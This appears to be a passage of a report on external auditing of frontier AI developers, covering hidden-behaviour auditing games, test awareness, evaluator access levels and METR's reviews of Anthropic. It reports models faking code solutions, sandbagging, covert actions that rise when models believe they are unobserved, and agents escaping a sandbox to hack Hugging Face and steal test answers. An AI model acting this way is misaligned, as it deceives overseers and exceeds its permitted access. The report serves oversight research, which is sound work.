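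The agent sometimes missed the answer even when its tools had revealed it. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. An interpretability tool picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Access to a model therefore does not guarantee understanding, which is one reason developers can draw wrong conclusions about their own models.

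The label "black-box" makes the best tools sound more widely available than they are. The agent saw only text, but it could send the model raw text without the usual chat format or write part of the model's reply for it. A chatbot's normal interface allows neither. An evaluator restricted to that interface is closer to the 35.5% in the table than to the 58%, and the developer decides whether to allow more access.

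Other experiments in 2026 had different results depending on the kind of access. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that a small amount of further training on one fixed set of examples brought out planted behaviours even when the auditor did not know what triggered them, but it has not yet compared the method with others. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits could not reveal a model's planted loyalty to a politician until the auditors knew whom it favoured, whereas a check of the training data flagged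 the problem.

These results support part of the 2024 claim and qualify the rest. Black-box access still cannot rule out hidden behaviour. Even AuditBench's best tool failed in 42% of runs. Further training and access to training data have repeatedly helped auditors. Reading a model's internals, which Casper and colleagues expected to give some of the best evidence, has helped in some experiments but done nothing or misled people in others. An evaluator who has to choose between kinds of access should probably ask first for permission to train the model further and search its training data.

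AuditBench does not measure the rate of false accusations, because every one of its 56 models had a hidden behaviour to find. An agent that makes ten guesses about a model with no hidden behaviour will produce ten unfounded suspicions. AuditBench's main results also come from variants of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

Nobody knows how well planted behaviours represent natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour leaves traces in a small part of the network, so a fault that developed gradually over the whole of a model's training could be harder to find. But models are rarely trained specifically not to confess their natural faults, which could make those faults easier to find. The success rates are useful for comparing tools but are a poor guide to how many faults an audit of a commercial model would miss.

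### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the test does not measure how the model will behave in use, and repeating the test does not fix this.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In every family of closed models, the newest scored highest. Needham and colleagues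 (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 where the model was working as an agent.

Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. The scores are reliable only if models answer honestly, and they also depend on whose conversations the evaluator uses as examples of real use. All the models judged Claude's conversations more natural than those of GPT or Gemini models, by enough to change how the models ranked. An evaluator comparing developers on test awareness could therefore get the order wrong just because of the choice of transcripts.

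Evaluators can also count how often models mention being tested while they work. Apollo Research gives some of these figures in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) and *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, and Li and colleagues collect others.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Runs of a test for scheming in which it reasoned about evaluations | Up to a third | Li and colleagues |
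| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated awareness, from earlier to later in training | 20% to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Samples showing awareness of a test of its alignment | 14% | Apollo Research |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Stated awareness | 0.8% | Apollo Research |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unstated awareness, inferred from activations | 6.5% | Apollo Research |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. The two figures for Mythos Preview matter most because they show that a model's written reasoning can reveal only a small part of its awareness. Anthropic found the unstated awareness by examining the model's internals. An outsider who could read only the chain of thought would have found about an eighth as much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar internal distinction in all six open-weight models it examined, and anyone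 can look for it in those models.

Evaluators can also treat developers unfairly if they count test awareness only when a model states it. A model that writes "this looks like a test" will seem less trustworthy than one that detects the same thing but does not mention it.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

If a model recognises a test but behaves as it otherwise would, the result is still valid. The best evidence that awareness of a test can change behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3. They edited the model's written reasoning and counted its covert actions. Removing passages about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the edited version is the better guide to real use, reporting only the 13.2% figure would have understated the rate of covert actions by almost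 half.

Evidence from other models is weaker. GPT-5 committed fewer covert actions in test environments where it more often said it was being evaluated, but Apollo Research found no consistent link within any one environment. The pattern may only show that some environments both look artificial and give the model little incentive to act covertly, rather than that GPT-5 behaved better because it thought it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

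The error can also go against the developer. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has realised it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. An evaluator who reports that a model committed blackmail in an invented office may be describing something it would never do in a real one. Evaluators would therefore be unfair if they treated a model's awareness of being tested only as a reason to mark it down.

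### Knowledge that the developer lacks too

When a model can tell it is being tested, giving an external evaluator everything the developer has may not reveal how the model behaves otherwise, because the developer often does not know either. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. According to the explanation quoted in Willison (2025), the model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what it would do in a real situation. An outside evaluator given the full results would have had the same unreliable data.

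Apollo Research reached a similar point with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model voiced so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo therefore gave no assessment of the model's alignment. This was fair to everyone concerned, because the evidence was too weak to clear the model and its awareness of being tested was no reason to fault it.

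Unlike Apollo, Anthropic could suppress an internal pattern associated with recognising tests, and its researchers found moderately more misaligned behaviour when they did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a simpler case, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it acted in a test as it did with real users. They could check the result because they had trained the behaviour themselves. For a commercial model, nobody has a known answer to check against, and changing its activations may alter more than its awareness of being tested.

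Apollo Research argues that when a developer suppresses a model's awareness of being tested in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo runs such evaluations and would benefit from the access, but the argument is sound, because two independent attempts are more informative than one when neither side knows the answer. Outsiders could repeat the developer's experiment, try others and find out whether the conclusion depends on how the developer ran it, though they still would not know the truth about the model.

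Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three kinds of remedy: making test environments resemble real use, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and directly suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. Each depends partly on the developer, which knows what real use looks like and controls the training data and the weights.

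Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a measure of awareness beside every safety result. The example of the 10,000 clean tests shows why. Suppose the model recognised 80% of them and would never misbehave in a test it recognised. Only about 2,000 tests could then have exposed a fault. If those 2,000 resemble real use, the upper limit rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, or from 3,000 failures a day to 15,000. If the model recognised every test, the clean results set no limit. An AUROC score does not convert directly into the share of tests recognised, so an evaluator can seldom calculate the corrected limit exactly. They can at least say that 3/*n* is too low.

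## Levels of access, from public use to employee-level access

An evaluator needs to read a model's activations to look for test awareness that the model never mentions, and needs the developer's usage records to check whether the tests resemble real use. A developer could grant either kind of access and refuse the other, so describing an evaluator as simply having more or less access is misleading.

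Charnock and colleagues divide access into three dimensions: the model, information about it, and the time available to work. Contact with the developer's staff is best treated as a fourth. Documents cover only what their writers thought to include, but an engineer can mention that her team abandoned a test halfway, or name the file the evaluator should have asked for. She may speak more freely without a manager in the room. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private interviews with staff.

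The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological risks of its model Claude Mythos 5.1. It argues that an outside assessor could draw public conclusions from all the non-public data behind the company's assessment, plus answers to follow-up questions. This assessor would not need the model's weights, because the job is to check an argument. An evaluator looking for a hidden behaviour, by contrast, has to work on the model itself.

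Slightly deeper access to a model can sometimes make up for having much less time to test it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, but an ordinary user sees only the one it outputs. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only repeat the question needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. If the developer reveals the probabilities, usually as logarithms called log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the figure from a single query.

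More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. A thousand pages of internal test reports are of little use to an evaluator who has only five days to read them and test the model. Charnock and colleagues think that black-box testers would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) even with the full training dataset. That may be too pessimistic, since Lamerton and Roger found that a check of the training data flagged a planted loyalty that black-box audits had missed.

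### Three levels of access

An evaluator with no special access has to wait for the public release and test what any customer can buy. Safety filters may hide what the model can do, usage limits may keep the sample too small, and any danger the evaluator finds has already reached the public. Beyond public access, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

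| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Business days | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the chain of thought and versions without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings for tools and sampling | At least 20 | More reliable estimates of what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack |
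| AL3 | Activations, gradients, free choice of training objective, the safety filters themselves | Breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 | The most accurate estimates, and whether the developer's reported safety results hold up |

Casper and colleagues counted the ability to retrain a model as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues place ordinary further training in the grey-box category, at AL2. Further training was the method that restored the sandbagging models to full performance in the auditing game, and at AL2 an evaluator could use it without seeing the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer this level of access without serious security risks.

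Parts of employee-level access have precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design, known vulnerabilities and the scores they produced. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* adds that the institutes had access at various stages of a model's development. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a model with private weights.

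They suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. But the risk has to be judged before the evaluation starts, usually by the developer. If the developer's own tests have missed a dangerous ability, it will offer the level of access at which outsiders are most likely to miss that ability too. A fairer default would be AL2 for every new model, with AL1 reserved for updates that an outsider can confirm are minor.

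### How many days evaluators have had

Many external evaluations have not met even AL1's standard for time. Charnock and colleagues take the first two figures below from Anthropic's system cards, and METR reported the third itself.

| Evaluation before release | Time | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | About 1 week | About 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 1 week or less | 25% or less |
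| Claude Opus 5.5, by METR (2026) | 10 business days | 50% |

Three evaluations of one developer's models are too few to show a trend. Narrow questions also take less time than broad ones, and METR's questions about Opus 5.5 were narrow. METR also already knew Anthropic's systems well. Still, Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. Such evaluators run tests they already have, and lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

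Giving the evaluator more time has drawbacks for both sides. The developer has to assign staff to the evaluation and may have to delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so an evaluator who starts four weeks early could end up reporting on a version that nobody will use.

An evaluator with continuing access avoids some of this pressure. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than assessments of one model at its public release. The periodic assessments also cover models that the company uses internally and never sells.

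### Four levels of assurance

Access levels describe what an evaluator is given to work with, while the four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) used by Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence other people can place in the evaluation's results.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. A typical finding might be that a model resisted a set of attacks, assuming the company supplied the version it claimed to. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the most capable.

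An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, verifies more of it independently, and considers the risks of the company as a whole. Such an audit could support a finding about whether the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, including one that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon.

AAL-3 removes more of the assumptions, and an AAL-4 auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything that could change the verdict. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so no audit in 2026 could guarantee that a determined developer had not hidden something important. A public summary that implied otherwise would be unfair to everyone who relied on it.

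More access to a model does not automatically produce more assurance. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model could examine every weight and still not know that the company was running a stronger model internally. The evaluator's conclusion about the first model might be excellent but would not cover the company's largest risk. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change, because a developer may alter a system within days of the audit.

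### What the AEF-1 standard asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include evaluation organisations such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, published AEF-1 in 2025, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its main requirement on access: "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

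The standard also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, system prompts, information about the training process and data, existing internal test results, and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well.

AEF-1's call for "sufficient" access suits a standard that has to cover many kinds of test, but it leaves room for argument. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for two versions of a model. One is as close as possible to the version the public will get, with the same tools and safeguards, and the other has no safety filters or safety training. The first shows what a typical user could do, and the second shows what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. SecureBio discloses which versions it had for each test and states in its public report when it considers its access inadequate.

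This lets the evaluator judge whether the access was sufficient, and the evaluator has less reason than the developer to exaggerate that. It cannot make a developer provide more access. But a reader who learns that SecureBio had no version of the model without safety filters will know that a low score may reflect the filters rather than the model's knowledge.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was building a system of external evaluators with three tiers of access. Reuters described the arrangement that day.

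| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators named | SecureBio | None | METR |
| What they see | What a narrowly scoped investigation requires | More information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see |
| Right to publish | Only with Anthropic's approval | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge | Similar to the second tier |

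SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, though Reuters does not place Faculty in a tier. It was in talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

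METR's six evaluators received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This may prove as valuable as the tools, because employees can mention problems that the evaluators didn't suspect and so couldn't have asked about in a formal request.

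Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and its models' architecture, and each exclusion has an obvious justification and a cost.

Evaluators need some information about real use, but customers have not agreed to let strangers read their conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a partial solution, in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Such a tool can reveal common patterns of use, but it is probably less useful for finding out what happened in a single strange conversation.

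If lawyers direct the internal investigation of an incident, some of the most useful records about it may become privileged. Companies need confidential legal advice, but an evaluator should at least be able to report that privilege covered an investigation, and how much of it.

Architecture is the hardest case because it is among a developer's most valuable secrets and can bear directly on safety. For example, someone who relies on a model's written chain of thought would want to know whether its design lets it reason at length without writing anything down. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk had led to disputes with evaluators.

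The lower tiers of access fall short of Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that the company thinks evaluators of frontier models must meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, access to information about how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. A first-tier evaluator cannot meet the last condition, because Anthropic must approve what the evaluator publishes. A first-tier review is still useful expert comment, but it should not be called "independent" when the evaluator is not free to publish bad news.

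### Can six people cover a frontier developer?

Anthropic compared METR's role with that of resident examiners, whom regulators place inside the largest banks to spot risks before they affect the public. The comparison fits in one respect, since a resident examiner learns how the bank normally works and so can notice anything unusual that a visitor with a checklist would probably miss.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners is unfavorable to Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures that have developed over decades. Six people with employee-level access also have as many documents to deal with as an employee does, and Krell expects them to spend most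 of their time keeping up. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing, but regards it as a pilot.

How much this matters depends on what the six are looking for. Suppose they can read 5% of the company's relevant records, chosen at random. If a problem appears in only one record, they have a 5% chance of finding it. If it appears in 60 records, the chance that they miss all of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding it. A small team can therefore detect a widespread habit, such as managers ignoring alarms, much more reliably than a single concealed incident. The team can also do better than random reading by asking staff where to look.

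Even smaller teams found vulnerabilities in METR's earlier work. According to METR's updates page, in early 2026 one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR reported in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several more. These are strong results for so little labour, but they also support Krell's point, because if one person can find several new vulnerabilities in three weeks, there are probably others that nobody had time to find.

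A team of six can produce credible findings of fault but is too small to declare a company sound. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could expand the team, though skilled people may be harder to find than funding.

The evaluator's independence is a more serious weakness in the comparison with banks than the number of people. Bank examiners act for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank did not choose them and cannot make them leave. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and experts told Reuters that they worry about the independence of evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI select themselves. But the invitation let METR see inside Anthropic in 2026 without waiting for a regulator to hire and train people who could do the job.

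### What investigating a misbehaving agent would take

Most of the access described so far is for estimating what a model might do. Someone investigating an incident has to explain what the model did, which requires different kinds of access.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Although OpenAI was the insider, it did not discover that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first signs of trouble, by which time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

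On July 28, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such cases. The Decoder's summary lists the questions and the kinds of access METR thought they would require, which correspond roughly as follows.

| Access | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | What did the agents do, how did their reasoning develop, and did they deceive people or collude with one another? |
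| The ability to run every model involved | Under what conditions does the behaviour recur, and would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? |
| Interviews with staff | Which safeguards were active, and what does the developer plan to change? |
| Automated searches of the training data | How often did similar incidents occur during training, and did particular training runs reward them? |
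| Experiments that remove part of the training data and train again | Did that part of the data cause the behaviour? |

Staff are the obvious people to ask which safeguards were switched on, though The Decoder does not tie the interviews to a particular question. Investigators would also need to run the corrected model in the same situations to learn whether a planned fix would work.

Each item makes up for a weakness in another. A transcript shows what happened once, and running the models again shows whether it was a fluke, though a model may recognise the reconstruction as a test. A search of the training data could reveal that a model had often earned high marks by breaking out of its environment, but this would still be a correlation. Training again without those examples comes closest to establishing the cause, but it is the most expensive step, and for a large model only the developer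 is likely to have the computing power.

METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could give the public the basic facts sooner. A quick inquiry based on transcripts can fairly report what the agents did, but it should not state why they did it.

OpenAI said it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the incident. A reader commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR and Redwood's report on an inquiry of this kind. The reader praised the investigators but called OpenAI's restrictions extreme, and said the investigators' access to future incidents depended entirely on the company's goodwill. The remark about goodwill raises the question of what access an evaluator can demand by right.

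### What the law gives evaluators

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers who sign should give external evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, access can be appropriate if it follows "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". They match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that the Code allows other readings.

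A standard based on common practice is weak when common practice is poor, just as a reasonable commander test is weak when it depends on the typical officer and typical officers have low standards. If every developer gives outsiders only a week and a chat window, that starts to look like best practice. The Code limits this danger by being specific in places. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Where the risk and the method call for it, evaluation teams should also receive the model's system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results, as well as the document that sets out its intended behaviour. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should get the model versions with the fewest safety measures, along with their chains of thought.

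The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, gives stronger rights to the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR and SecureBio cannot use these powers unless the Commission appoints them.

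American state law mainly requires disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using outside assessors. They must also state the extent to which outside assessors helped assess a new model, but they can comply by reporting that none did. The Act also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which may reveal facts that evaluators did not know to ask about. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives outside evaluators no general right to examine a model.

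UA.News reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations. But the deepest access an American non-profit has had came from a developer that granted it voluntarily.

### Leaks, thefts and escapes

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can train a model further and study its safety filters will learn ways to defeat those filters, and criminals would value that knowledge. Researchers have even used log-probabilities to work out secret details of a model's size and architecture. A dishonest evaluator could also use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack.

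Attackers now target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that a sustained campaign against it began in early May. The attackers seemed to want money and may also have wanted access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. In a separate incident that year, thieves stole one of its keys to public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

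*How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's safeguards, which include outside security experts, tests and audits at least once a year, and regular reviews of who can see what. These measures were already in place when the attacks happened, so they cannot have removed the danger, though they may have helped contain it.

The risk grows with the number of evaluators. If each of ten organisations has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 18%. With three organisations it is about 6%. This is a reason to give deep access to a few evaluators and shallower access to many, which is roughly what Anthropic's tiers do. The drawback is that the public then depends heavily on the judgement of those few.

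What a thief could take matters at least as much as the likelihood of theft. A developer can cancel a stolen key within minutes but cannot recall stolen weights. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend interfaces that let evaluators use grey-box and some white-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For documents, they suggest temporary accounts, reading rooms on the developer's premises and logs of who opened which file. They conclude that developers can probably manage the security risks. The attacks on METR later that year make that conclusion look somewhat optimistic for material that evaluators keep on their own systems, but they do not weaken the case for letting outsiders examine models and documents on the developer's systems.

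A model could also cause harm without being stolen. After its models misbehaved in environments run by other organisations, Anthropic asked every outside tester of unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of precautions, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A developer can fairly refuse to give an evaluator such a model until the evaluator shows that it can contain the model.

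Developers can also use security as an excuse to refuse access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of leading developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". That leaves the developer to decide when it is appropriate. An evaluator can test a refusal by asking whether the developer would allow the same work on its own premises and computers. If the developer is worried about theft, this arrangement should address most of that concern. It also creates a risk for the evaluator, because a developer that supplies the laptops may be able to see which files the evaluator opens.

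## Confidential evidence and how it can be checked

An evaluator with employee-level access can read evidence that nobody else outside the company may see. That closes the evaluator's information gap, but the public still has to take the evaluator's word for what the evidence contains. A trusted reviewer can help by reading the full record and telling the public whether the parts withheld from them matter. The developer and the evaluator can also use special hardware or cryptography to show that a result is genuine without revealing the evidence behind it.

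### A reviewer who has read the hidden passages

Anthropic tried the first remedy in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report alongside a review by METR, whose staff had read the unredacted version.

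METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) asked what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were good, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any hidden passage bore on METR's disagreements with the report. The last question matters most to readers because missing text could change the verdict. METR found only two hidden items that were material to its assessment: an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up the training of Claude Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both.

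METR's questions also exposed an error. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the models' chains of thought, which could teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody who saw only the public version could have prompted that correction.

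The checks on Anthropic's honesty were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify the estimate of training scale. Anthropic's case held up under expert questioning, but that questioning might not have exposed a deliberate attempt to deceive METR.

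### Right conclusion, weak argument

In its 2026 reviews, METR repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the argument for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, partly because the model might recognise the tests. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

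METR reported that the five passages Anthropic had redacted had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic's private replies to more than two dozen questions mattered more, and some led METR to soften or drop an objection. For example, METR had worried about an automated scan for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic told it privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR marked the objections that private correspondence had changed, so readers could at least see where it had relied on something they had not read.

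Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and advised readers to consult the review of the original (METR, 2026). This is good practice, because otherwise a developer's corrections would remove the evidence that its first draft needed them.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) shows the value of seeing the underlying record. Anthropic's case on automated research rested mainly on a staff survey, in which it reported that none of the 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the review, five of the 16 had at first given other answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then counted all of them as answering no. METR learned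 in correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question.

The survey also gave employees no way to say that the chance was tiny. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so all 16 could have picked it while believing that the chance was 40%. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. A headline that METR "agrees with Anthropic" would have been true, but it would have left out the survey's flaw and METR's reliance on other evidence.

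METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that the first review, on misalignment, questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. For the second, on automated research, METR read both the public and the private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers who know which way a redacted document misleads can correct for it, at least roughly.

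### An estimate without most of its evidence

On the same day, November 5, METR published a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which it had worked on from August 12 to October 29. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the study's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain.

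METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive. According to passages thezvi quotes, METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR had kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to state whether its findings depended on them. In its statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. This was unusual for METR. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, says that no redacted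 information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

Readers cannot get the confidential evidence by asking METR's staff. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and warns that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal a secret.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" and so increase the danger. This is a serious reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but it does not explain why a second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality could not read it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic,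 and thezvi supports the suggestion.

### What a reader may fairly believe

METR's main findings are not equally dependent on hidden evidence.

| Finding | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The scores, including those of unreleased models | That Anthropic measured the unreleased models properly |
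| Abilities are improving about twice as fast (1.3 to 3) | The benchmark trend and summaries of interviews and surveys | How METR weighed the redacted evidence |
| AI is responsible for most of the speed-up | Summaries of interviews and surveys, and METR's assurance that faster growth in computing power was not the cause | Most of the reasoning |
| No major bottleneck is visible for the next 12 months | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis | Nearly everything |

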